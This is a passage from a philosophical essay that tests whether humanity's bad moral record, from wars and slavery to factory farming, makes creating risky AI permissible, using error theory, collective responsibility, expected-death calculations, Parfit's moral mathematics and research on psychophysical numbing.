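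Difficulty can still reduce blame. A junior engineer who would lose his visa if he resigned deserves more sympathy than a founder with a fortune, and both deserve more if everyone around them says the work is safe. But most moral failures, such as losing one's temper with a toddler, are hard to avoid in some way, so if difficulty cancelled duties, people would be obliged to do only what they found easy.

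### If nothing is right or wrong

Some people who call humans amoral mean, more radically, that there is no morality for anyone to respond to. Philosophers call this view moral error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains that error theorists think about morality roughly as atheists think about religion. They hold that people who say stealing is wrong are trying to state a fact, but that no such fact exists.

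The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, argued that objective moral demands would be very strange because they would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted. Richard Joyce, who also defends error theory, thinks that morality requires such reasons and that they don't exist.

One argument for error theory starts from a claim about human beings:

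1. Someone morally ought to do something only if they are a moral agent.
2. Moral agents must be capable of deserving praise and blame, which requires a certain kind of control over what they do.
3. Nobody has that kind of control.
4. So it is never true that anyone morally ought to do anything.

Fischer and Ravizza would reject the third step if the control in question is guidance control, because ordinary people have plenty of it. But if the argument succeeds, creating AI is not wrong, which seems to be what its defenders want.

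Even if creating AI is not impermissible, it does not follow that it is permissible, unless every act must be one or the other. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, explain why error theorists can deny that every act must be one or the other. Imagine a community whose members believe that every house is either spiritually pure or impure. A visitor who doesn't believe in spiritual purity will deny that a particular house is impure, but she won't agree that it is pure, because she thinks that houses have neither property. Similarly, an error theorist, who thinks that acts are neither permissible nor impermissible, can deny that creating AI is impermissible without accepting that it is permissible.

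A defender could insist that "permissible" just means "not wrong", which is how most people use the word when they assume that some acts are wrong. Streumer and Wodak consider this arbitrary, because one could just as well define "impermissible" as "not permissible", and then everything would be impermissible. A permission that comes from the absence of all wrongs is also of little use to an AI company, because if it may build a superintelligence on those grounds, then governments may ban the project and saboteurs may cut the cables to its data centre.

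Error theory also undermines the premises of the bad-record argument. If it is true, wars and factory farms would still cause suffering, but they would not be wrong, and creating AI would be neither morally better nor worse than they are.

Someone who accepts this can still act on their desires, as the philosopher Joel Marks does. He defended Kantian ethics in a magazine column for ten years before he gave up morality. In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)*, he writes that he no longer believes that experimenting on live animals is wrong, but he doesn't believe that it is permissible either. He just doesn't like it. He remains a vegetarian because he does not want animals to suffer for trivial purposes. To change other people's minds, he would tell them what happens on factory farms and hope that they cared. If they didn't, he could still try to persuade enough shoppers and voters to reduce the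 suffering. Marks also denies that an amoralist must be selfish, since a person can want a neighbour's welfare even more than their own.

Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and most people want their children to stay alive too. On Marks's view, they can act on those desires by trying to stop a dangerous AI system, and a company can act on its investors' desire for profit by trying to build one. Humanity's record might help them predict one another's behaviour, but it would not excuse anybody, because nobody would have done anything morally wrong.

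Some error theorists extend the theory beyond morality. IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?* argues that the best arguments for the theory apply to all judgements about what people have reason to do or believe. If so, nobody has a reason either to stop AI development or to continue it.

Error theory is also very controversial. Critics can deny that moral claims presuppose objective values in Mackie's sense, or that objective moral demands are too strange to exist. Many people are more confident that torturing a child is wrong than they could be in any argument to the contrary. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* even argues that Mackie believed in moral values but thought that people create them. On such a view, moral facts might resemble the price of a diamond, which depends on human attitudes but is still a fact. Creating AI could then be wrong even if nothing is wrong independently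 of human attitudes.

### Who "humanity" is

Even if humanity has a terrible moral record, it may not be the kind of thing that excuses or permissions apply to. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them. They say it is responsible for a choice only if it also faces a morally significant decision, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

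A company can meet these conditions, and its decision may differ from what most of its directors want. Suppose three directors agree that they should release a model only if it is both safe and legal.

| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on safety and legality separately and acts on the results, the company releases the model even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. It makes sense to call this the company's decision because the company has a procedure for making decisions.

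Humanity has no such procedure. The United Nations comes closest, but it cannot make decisions for everyone alive, let alone for the dead. Humans have no common plan for AI, and nobody asked most of them whether they wanted one.

Groups without a procedure may sometimes be responsible too. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to act together, for example if they watch one passenger kill another on a train when they could easily have stopped him. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, thinks such strangers can be to blame if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. That may be obvious on a train, but billions of people would need to know what to do about AI and how to do it together, and at present they don't. If they did, Held's argument would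 support a duty to organise against the danger, which does little to help the case of the companies creating it.

Another problem is how a group's responsibility passes to its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a dispute over whether members can be responsible for harm that other members caused. Held later suggested that the responsibility of a random gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) objects that people who calmly watch someone drown do not divide the responsibility between them. That seems right, because each onlooker could have jumped in or called for help, and a bigger crowd would not make any of them less guilty. But then each person answers for what they did or could have done. An engineer born in 1995 could do nothing about the Atlantic slave trade, and being human does not make her responsible for it.

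Companies and states have records of their own. An AI company that has hidden a dangerous fault must answer for that. The United States is still the state that dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, so that part of humanity's record belongs to the United States in a way that it doesn't belong to Bolivia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers believe only individuals can be morally responsible. If they are right, even the records of companies and states belong to particular people.

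A company might be amoral even if its employees are not. Its rules could exclude every consideration except profit, so that an engineer's warning about safety never reaches the people who make decisions. Under List and Pettit's conditions, such a company may be unfit to be blamed for what it builds. But people wrote those rules, and the directors could change them at their next meeting.

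## Comparing humanity's record with the creation of AI

If people can do wrong, they have a record to answer for. Premise 2 of the bad-record argument holds that creating AI is no worse than what that record already contains, or adds little to it. Testing this premise requires figures for both humanity and AI. The figures for humanity are more reliable, though estimates of deaths in twentieth-century wars still differ by tens of millions.

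### War and mass killing

According to Our World in Data's *War and Peace*, more than 37 million people have died fighting in wars since 1800. *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century* (Leitenberg, 2006) estimates about 231 million deaths for the twentieth century alone. The figures are compatible because the first covers only people who were fighting, while the second, according to a summary of Leitenberg's paper, also includes civilians, victims of genocide, prisoners who died in camps and people who starved because of what their governments did.

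How bad humanity's record looks depends on which deaths are counted. Roughly 2 million people died in Cambodia under Pol Pot, but Leitenberg writes that the regime directly killed only 80,000 to 100,000 of them. The rest died of hunger or disease as a result of its policies. He also complains that one database of armed conflicts left out the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which hardly any of the victims died in battle. A moral record should use the broader count, since a government that seizes a province's grain is responsible for the famine that follows.

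The broader count is also less precise. Leitenberg puts the deaths between 1945 and 2000 at 40 million, plus or minus 10–20%, while another researcher's tallies came to about half that. The historian Eric Hobsbawm gave a total of 187 million for 1914 to 1991, but the only source he cited had estimated 167 to 175 million.

The killing has recently increased. *UCDP* (2026), from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports that organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, or about 3 in every 100,000 people alive. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) uses the programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000. This 4% difference is much smaller than the uncertainties in the comparison with AI.

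### Slavery and slaughter

According to Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, or about one in every 160 people. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The total was 10 million higher than the estimate for 2016. Walk Free and its partners combined household surveys with records of trafficking victims because no single source was reliable enough. Campaigners still used the 2021 figure at a forum in Nairobi in 2026, where one speaker said it was probably an undercount because many victims never appear in any statistics, according to The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026).

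We can't simply add the people held in slavery to the war dead, because a man killed in 2025 is counted in only one year, while a woman held in a forced marriage for twenty years would be counted in every one of them. To compare slavery with killing, we would have to decide how many years of captivity are as bad as a death, and we can't settle that with a survey.

The numbers for animals are far larger. People kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. The number of fish is less certain because fisheries record their catch in tonnes. Researchers divide the tonnage by the typical weight of each species, which gives between one and two trillion wild fish a year, and farmed fish add perhaps another hundred billion. If these deaths count even slightly, they may outweigh the rest of humanity's record, which consists mainly of what people have done to one another.

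### The credit side

A moral record also includes good deeds. Around 1800, about four in ten children died before they were five. Today fewer than one in 25 do, largely because people built sewers, developed vaccines and vaccinated other people's children. Two centuries ago slavery was legal in much of the world, and campaigners have since made it illegal almost everywhere. However, in a statement for the International Day for the Abolition of Slavery, reported in Prothom Alo's *UN urges global action to end modern slavery in all its forms*, the United Nations treats abolition as a promise made in the 1926 Slavery Convention and not yet fulfilled.

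People disagree about whether all this amounts to moral progress. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humanity is becoming less violent and wars are becoming rarer. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) notes that anthropologists have disputed this, and reports that deaths in conflict rose from 187,000 in 2024 to 244,600 in 2025. A one-year rise can't refute a claim about centuries, but the evidence about earlier centuries is poor. Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* warns that the data are incomplete, particularly for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Wars missing from the records make the past look more peaceful than it was, so better records might strengthen Pinker's case.

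The answer also depends on whether we count deaths or the risk to each person. If the population doubles while killings rise by half, each person's risk of being killed falls by a quarter, yet more people are killed. Counting animals could change the answer too. Someone who cares about chickens could reasonably think the world has become much worse since 1800, even though far fewer children die.

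A fair comparison counts the benefits and harms of both humanity and AI, but it is easy to leave out one side's benefits. A defender of AI might subtract the diseases it could cure from the deaths it could cause, then compare the result with humanity's crimes alone. A critic who praises human hospitals but lists only AI's dangers makes the same mistake.

### Wrongs we may not recognise

The list of humanity's wrongs may also be missing some of the largest. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our own society is probably responsible for a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious wrongdoing that affects people on a large scale and involves many members of society, comparable to victimising a million people a year.

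Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people, tortured them or fought unnecessary wars, and many of those responsible seem to have had a clear conscience. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams sees no reason to believe that ours is the first generation to get morality right. He admits that he is not a historian and that he relies largely on impression when judging how sincere past wrongdoers were.

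He also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or giving so little to the poor, is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. It is then more likely than not that at least one practice is a catastrophe, even though we are confident that each one is not.

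The result depends on the assumption that the 15 judgements are independent. If they all rest on the same moral outlook, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 95%. Williams points out that some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. This lowers the chance that all 15 judgements are right. If all 15 possible mistakes excluded one another, the chance that one of them was real would be 15 times 5%, or 75%.

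The list is also open to challenge. One of Williams's examples is the roughly 800,000 American couples who divorce each year after solemnly promising to stay together, and many people would put the chance that this is a moral catastrophe far below 5%. With only five serious candidates at 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 23%. Williams thinks a full list would have many more than 15 entries, some much likelier than 5%. Factory farming is an obvious example, though some people already recognise it as a catastrophe. They include a blogger who endorses Williams's argument in a post that shares his title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*.

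Williams's argument supports premise 2 less than it first seems to. It lengthens the list of human wrongs, which makes any one addition look smaller, but creating AI could itself be one of the wrongs that our generation fails to see. We also can't say that creating AI is no worse than an unidentified wrong, since we don't know how bad that wrong is.

Williams's proposed remedy creates a further difficulty for the defender. He wants societies to make rapid intellectual progress so that they find their moral mistakes sooner, and to stay flexible so that they can correct them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. AI could speed up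 the search for moral mistakes, but a takeover by an AI system, or by a small group using one, could lock in one set of values far more firmly than any constitutional amendment.

### What creating AI could add

How much danger AI adds depends on what would happen without it. If one company held back, a rival might train a similar model six months later, but if the whole industry held back, nobody would train one. Five companies could each truthfully claim that withdrawing would barely reduce the danger, even though together they created nearly all of it. The version of the argument that relies on AI adding little danger is therefore much easier to defend for one company than for AI development as a whole.

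Estimates of the danger vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about one in ten that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe, which includes but is not limited to extinction, within a century. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 95%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Others think the whole scenario is science fiction. These estimates are not all for the same event, so averaging them would be a mistake. No one can calculate the risk from thousands of past cases, as an insurer can for house fires.

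AI could also add suffering of its own. People who worry about superintelligence already assume that a machine could have a human mental property to a degree far beyond the human level. Beckers argues that it would be arbitrary to apply this assumption to intelligence but not to suffering. Suffering also accumulates more easily than intelligence, since torturing two identical minds causes twice as much suffering as torturing one, even though the two together may be no cleverer. A fast machine might live through years of distress during a few seconds of a failed experiment, and a fault in widely copied software could affect billions of machines before anyone noticed. Beckers concludes that artificial suffering could exceed all human suffering, past and present.

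Beckers also considers a reply that closely resembles premise 2, that AI isn't special because everything humans do risks causing extreme suffering in the future. Even curing cancer, on this view, might save the life of a future dictator. He answers that no acceptable policy could guarantee a future without extreme human suffering, whereas never creating AI would guarantee that no AI suffers. He treats the possibility of such a guarantee as unique to the risk of AI suffering.

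AI suffering doesn't seem to be uniquely avoidable. We could also guarantee that no chicken suffers in a factory farm by closing the farms. Much of the worst of humanity's record, including the Atlantic slave trade, was avoidable in the same way. Beckers has good reason to think that AI suffering would be inexcusable, but not that it would differ in kind from the suffering humans have already chosen to cause. His argument also depends on machines being conscious, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

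But the benefits could be just as large. Williams cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that delaying a cure for old age by one year would result in more deaths than there were people in Canada, then about 32 million. If AI brought such a cure forward by even a few years, it would prevent more deaths than most wars have caused. However, nobody knows whether such a cure is possible, or whether AI would find it sooner than human researchers.

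### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how these quantities interact. Its numbers, including the risk and the weights, are made up for illustration.

Suppose that creating a powerful AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 1% of 8.2 billion, or 82 million. A university history text, *The Age of World War*, puts the deaths from the Second World War at 70 million, and other common estimates range from 60 to 75 million. By this measure, creating the AI is somewhat worse than the deadliest war in history, and as bad as 335 years of organised violence at the 2025 rate.

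If each of the 80 billion land animals killed in a year counts for a thousandth of a person, the yearly toll is equivalent to 80 million human deaths, and creating the AI is about as bad as killing animals for meat for one year. Williams uses the same method for the roughly 100 million pigs that Americans slaughter each year. At a hundredth of a person each, they are equivalent to a million people.

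The ranking depends almost entirely on the weight. The last column below gives the extinction risk at which creating AI would cause the same expected loss as one year of killing land animals.

| Weight of one animal | One year's toll, in human deaths | Equivalent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 800 million | 9.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 80 million | 0.98% |
| 1/10,000 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

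Someone who accepts a 1% risk of extinction and gives animals a hundredth of a person's weight should think that a year of farming is almost ten times worse than creating the AI. If they give animals a ten-thousandth of a person's weight, they should think that creating the AI is about ten times worse. Biologists can find out whether a chicken feels pain, and perhaps how intensely, but no experiment can show how much its pain or death matters compared with a person's, because that is a moral question.

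The comparison also depends on the period it covers, because the risk in the example is taken once, whereas people kill animals every year. If each animal counts for a thousandth of a person, the toll over a decade is equivalent to 800 million human deaths, which again puts farming far ahead. Including fish could change the ranking on its own. If people kill a trillion fish a year and each counts for only a ten-thousandth of a person, that adds the equivalent of 100 million human deaths a year.

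The calculation also leaves out future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. A 1% risk of losing them is an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, which is more than 60,000 years of killing land animals if each animal counts as a thousandth of a person.

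Many philosophers reject this addition. They argue that people who never exist can't be deprived of anything, so extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved. On this view, if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone being wronged. Including future people also leads to odd rankings. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 500 million lives, more than twice as many as were lost in all the wars and conflicts of the twentieth century. Almost any project with some remote connection to human survival would then matter more than stopping a war. A defender of AI could use the same numbers if AI might prevent, say, a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction.

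Even if future people are not counted, expected deaths differ from actual deaths. The 82 million expected deaths in the example are an average over a 99% chance that the AI kills nobody and a 1% chance that it kills 8.2 billion people. The Second World War killed real people, whereas the AI may never kill anyone. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has done something seriously wrong, but most people would rather be him than a drunk driver who killed a child.

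A small risk of everyone dying may be worse than certainly losing the same expected number of lives. If 82 million people died, more than 8 billion others would remain to bury them and look after their children, but extinction would leave no survivors. Someone who cares about this difference could consider a 1% risk of extinction worse than the Second World War, even if its expected death toll were lower.

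### Intention, carelessness and repair

We can't tell from the number of deaths how wrong an act is or how much blame it deserves. A person who kills intentionally aims at the death, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A reckless person knows about an unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person doesn't notice such a risk, although a reasonably careful person would.

The claim that creating AI is no worse than what humans have already done is strongest when acts are judged by intention, provided nobody builds the AI as a weapon. The fighters who massacred civilians in El Fasher meant to kill them, while an engineer who trains a language model hopes nobody will be hurt. By this measure, creating AI is much less bad than a massacre, even if its expected death toll is a thousand times higher.

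Still, good intentions don't make the developers innocent. A chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25% has noticed the risk, so if things go badly he can't say he was merely negligent. He is reckless unless he has a good enough reason to take the risk. A junior engineer who has never heard the warnings might be negligent instead.

Honest mistakes complicate the comparison further. Williams imagines Nazis who sincerely believed they were doing right. He thinks their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved but could not change how morally terrible their lives were. He also thinks it matters little whether such a person was wrong about morality or about the facts. In his view, a man who wanted to kill Jews because he thought they deserved it was not much guiltier than one who wanted to kill them because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy.

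By the same reasoning, a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe could be acting as badly as one who thinks human extinction wouldn't matter. This seems too harsh if the first developer spent years testing the system and asked outsiders to check the results. The conspiracy theorist in Williams's example believed something absurd, and he had strong reason to question a belief that required him to kill people. How much a factual mistake excuses someone surely depends on how hard they tried to avoid it.

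The number of people who share the responsibility also matters, because far fewer people build the most powerful AI systems than produced humanity's record. If 10,000 people did all the important work on the AI in the illustrative example, the expected toll would be 8,200 deaths per person. Dividing the deaths equally is crude, because some of the 10,000 matter more than others and a company could replace many of them. But hardly anyone in history has contributed to that many deaths, so it is misleading to excuse the project by comparing it with the crimes of an entire species.

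Finally, some wrongs leave people able to stop and make amends. Abolition came too late for those who had died in slavery, but it freed the living, and their descendants can still demand compensation. After the Second World War, courts tried some of the people responsible for atrocities. Williams's remedy for moral catastrophes assumes that someone will be left to recognise the wrong, end it and compensate the victims. Human extinction would make all of this impossible. A permanent AI takeover might leave people alive to recognise the wrong but unable to do anything about it. But not all harms from AI are irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and compensate the patients.

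### Consequences and rights

Consequentialists rank acts by how good or bad their actual or expected results are. On rights-based views, what an act does to each person also matters, and some acts, such as murder and enslavement, are gravely wrong even when their overall results are good. The two approaches can rank these three activities differently: the one-sided killing of civilians in 2025, one year of killing land animals for food, and the creation of an AI with a 1% risk of extinction. The comparison below excludes future generations and the benefits of each activity.

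| Measure of "worse" | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, animals count for nothing | AI | Massacres | Farming |
| Expected deaths, each animal counts for 1/100 of a person | Farming | AI | Massacres |
| Deliberate violations of rights, only humans have rights | Massacres | AI | Farming |
| Deliberate violations of rights, animals have them too | Farming | Massacres | AI |

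The last two rows simplify a lot. Philosophers disagree about whether exposing people to a risk without their consent violates their rights, and some who believe in animal rights would still consider killing a person worse than killing any number of chickens. But the table shows that "no worse than what humans already do" has no single meaning. A rights theorist could accept the claim about AI because of the massacres, while a consequentialist who gives animals no weight rejects it.

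The benefits of AI widen the disagreement. A consequentialist can weigh them against the risk. If AI were certain to bring a cure for old age forward by three years, it would prevent about 96 million deaths on Bostrom's figure, more than the 82 million expected deaths in the example. If AI had only a 10% chance of bringing the cure forward, it would have to do so by about 26 years to outweigh the risk. Beckers would not weigh all benefits equally, because he thinks preventing suffering is more important than creating pleasure. He asks us to imagine a button equally likely to break a stranger's leg or heal a stranger's broken leg, when neither person has any say. Most people would refuse to press it. This is a reason to give little weight to any entertainment AI might provide, but a weaker reason to dismiss a cure, which would itself prevent suffering.

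Rights theorists object to adding up gains and losses across different people. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. An AI company differs from the surgeon because it imposes a small risk of death rather than killing a chosen person. But a rights theorist could still ask how the company would justify that risk to a farmer in Bolivia who never agreed to it and might not live long enough to benefit from the cure.

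## Whether past wrongs make a further wrong smaller or permissible

Even if creating AI is, on some fair measure, no worse than what humans have already done, or adds only a small fraction to it, the defender still needs premise 3 to get from that comparison to the conclusion that creating AI is permissible. Defenders often argue for premise 3 by adding up the harms of war, farming and global warming, so that AI looks small beside the total.

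### Shares of a total

In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says the first mistake is to judge an act by its share of the total benefit that a group produces. He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people are enough to raise the lift and save the miners, and four are on their way. A fifth person could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The miners will live whether or not she joins, but the ten will die if she does. Judging her act by its share of the total would wrongly favour joining, because each of the five rescuers would be credited with saving twenty lives.

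Counting by shares can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners would be only twenty-five, so counting by shares favors leaving, but all hundred miners would then die. Parfit instead compares everything that would follow from each act open to her, regardless of how many other people helped to cause it.

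His rescuers divide a result they produce together. The small-addition version of the argument about AI divides AI's harm by a total that other people produced, many of them centuries ago. This mistake is slightly different but has the same remedy.

A man who kills his neighbour for her savings raises the year's murder total by 0.1% if his city has a thousand other murders that year, and doubles it if there is only one other. Either way, the neighbour loses thirty years of life and her children lose their mother. The number of other murders could change some effects of the crime, but the percentage doesn't measure those effects. In the more violent year, people who already lock their doors may not become much more frightened, while overworked detectives may fail to catch the killer before he kills again.

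The small-addition version of the argument is slightly stronger for risks than for deaths, because humanity can die out only once. Suppose other dangers have a 20% chance of causing extinction this century, and AI independently has a 10% chance. Humanity's chance of surviving falls from 80% to 72%, so AI adds eight percentage points to the risk instead of ten. If the other dangers had a 95% chance, AI would add only half a point. So the argument has some force if humanity is almost certainly doomed already, which few of its proponents seem to believe. With 8.2 billion people alive, even half a point is an expected loss of 41 million lives.

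Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. She also should not ignore it if thousands of components each carry that chance every day.

A company might reply that its contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause severe pain. He argues that each acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone, because they inflict the suffering together. An act can therefore be wrong even if it makes nobody noticeably worse off.

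A variation of the case gives the defender more support. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, and nobody feels any difference. Parfit is inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he admits that many people disagree and that their view is not implausible. If they are right, adding imperceptibly to existing suffering may be permissible when nobody else is adding to it. This might justify creating a chatbot that wastes a second of everyone's day, but not an AI system that kills people, because being killed is not an imperceptible harm.

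### Why the mistake is tempting

People judge by proportion rather than absolute number, even when lives are at stake and the arithmetic is easy. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). The name comes from research on the senses, which found that people notice a candle in a dark room but barely notice it in sunlight.

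In the first study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small developing country. They compared programmes for roads or jobs with programmes to bring clean water to Rwandan refugees. Each water programme would save 4,500 lives, but one served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. On a scale from −6 to +6, the students' average preference for the water programme was 0.45 when it served the small camp and −0.20 when it served the large one. The researchers then asked directly where it was better to save the lives. About 44% chose the small camp and 42% had no preference, although nearly all of them had just said that the two programmes would save the same number of lives.

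The second study asked 162 students about sending a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The preference doesn't seem to come from a sensible worry that scarce water might start a riot in a huge camp or that the disease might spread again, because the students would then have been most reluctant to help the large camp where water was scarcest, and they weren't.

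In the third study, 165 students were asked how many lives a medical treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. Later, when all the students compared the treatments side by side and saw how many lives each would save, most ranked them by that number. People seem to make the mistake less often when they can see what each option would change.

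*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites two other studies that found the same pattern. But Fetherstonhaugh's students judged imaginary rescues, and the argument about AI concerns causing harm. An earlier experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe is closer to that argument because it asked people to judge death tolls from wars. People's sense of a war's size grew much more slowly than its death toll, but this distortion almost vanished when the researchers gave the toll as deaths per day. Someone who finds AI's possible victims negligible beside the twentieth century's 231 million dead may be making a similar error.

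Moral licensing, in which people who have done something good then feel freer to do something bad, is a less convincing explanation because the bad-record argument starts from bad deeds. It would better describe a laboratory that pays for safety research and then feels entitled to take a risk.

The evidence for moral licensing is also mixed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weaker results often went unpublished. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* retested a well-known finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, confirmed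 it. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, notes that Many Labs 3, a large replication project, reproduced another early result, though with a smaller effect.

Whether participants are being watched may explain some of the disagreement. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues pooled 115 experiments and found a licensing effect of 0.65 standard deviations when someone was watching the participants but only 0.13 when nobody was. Ferguson (2024), using data from 31,242 participants, found that good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards. This line of research has also found that people who start with a bad deed sometimes carry on and sometimes try to make up for it. A bad record could therefore make people either more careless or more careful about AI, but feeling entitled to take a risk doesn't make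 it permissible.

### When two wrongs make a right

When Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin visited Canada in the 1970s, members of parliament asked him about his country's treatment of Jews and Ukrainians. He replied that such problems existed around the world, and mentioned black people in the United States and the Irish in the United Kingdom. Groarke's *When Two Wrongs Make A Right* treats this reply as a clear fallacy, because discrimination elsewhere did not require the Soviet Union to discriminate.

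MercatorNet's *Do two wrongs really make a right?* quotes a textbook in which the philosopher Trudy Govier defines the fallacy as reasoning that if society tolerates one wrong, it should also tolerate a similar one. Premise 3 of the bad-record argument invites this inference.

But Groarke thinks that textbooks are wrong to condemn every argument of this kind. Lying and injuring people are normally wrong, but it is not wrong to lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is hiding, or to injure someone if that is the only way to stop an attack. Groarke argues that an earlier wrong can justify an otherwise wrong act if the act tries to prevent or relieve the unjust consequences of that wrong, and if no morally better response is available.

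Creating AI mostly fails the requirement that the act respond to the earlier wrong. Companies don't train language models to relieve the consequences of the Atlantic slave trade, and they would presumably train them even if humanity had never done wrong. Two cases from Parfit show why this matters. In both, X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. In the first, Y kills him before the poison works. In the second, Y can save a stranger's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once, and he does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y acts wrongly in the first case but rightly in the second. A company that would have built its AI regardless of humanity's crimes is more like Y in the first case.

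Some AI projects do respond to a wrong. A team might build a system to design cheap meat substitutes, hoping to put factory farms out of business. To justify building it on those grounds, the team would have to show that no better response was available, just as a person acting in self-defence may use only as much force as they need to stop the attack. If a specialised tool could design the substitutes, the team could not use the suffering of chickens to justify building a superintelligence.

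One of Groarke's examples is close to the small-addition version. When Indigenous protesters occupied a 14-acre park in Kenora, Ontario, a supporter asked what 14 acres were compared with the 14 million square miles stolen from them. Groarke grants that the protesters were responding to an injustice but objects that the argument doesn't show they had no better way to achieve their aim. The tiny fraction plays no part in his assessment. The protesters also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because they belonged to the people harmed by the earlier wrong. Enslaved people and the survivors of massacres did not ask anyone to build a dangerous machine for them, and the machine could kill them too.

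*Tu Quoque?* (2002) points out that some *tu quoque* replies are really sound arguments from a contract, a precedent or a rule of tit for tat. If two laboratories agree to delay a dangerous model and one breaks the agreement, the other may no longer owe it any restraint. But neither laboratory can release the other from what it owes to people who never signed the agreement.

A *tu quoque* reply can also expose a double standard. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, insists that the two cases must be relevantly similar. A child who has to go to bed at half past seven may complain that his father stays up late, but adults need less sleep. Similarly, a critic might want AI companies to prove that their products could never contribute to a death, though she has never demanded such proof from carmakers and cars kill more than a million people a year. She is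 probably applying a double standard if the product is a spam filter, but if it is a system that might kill everyone, she can reply that cars pose no such risk.

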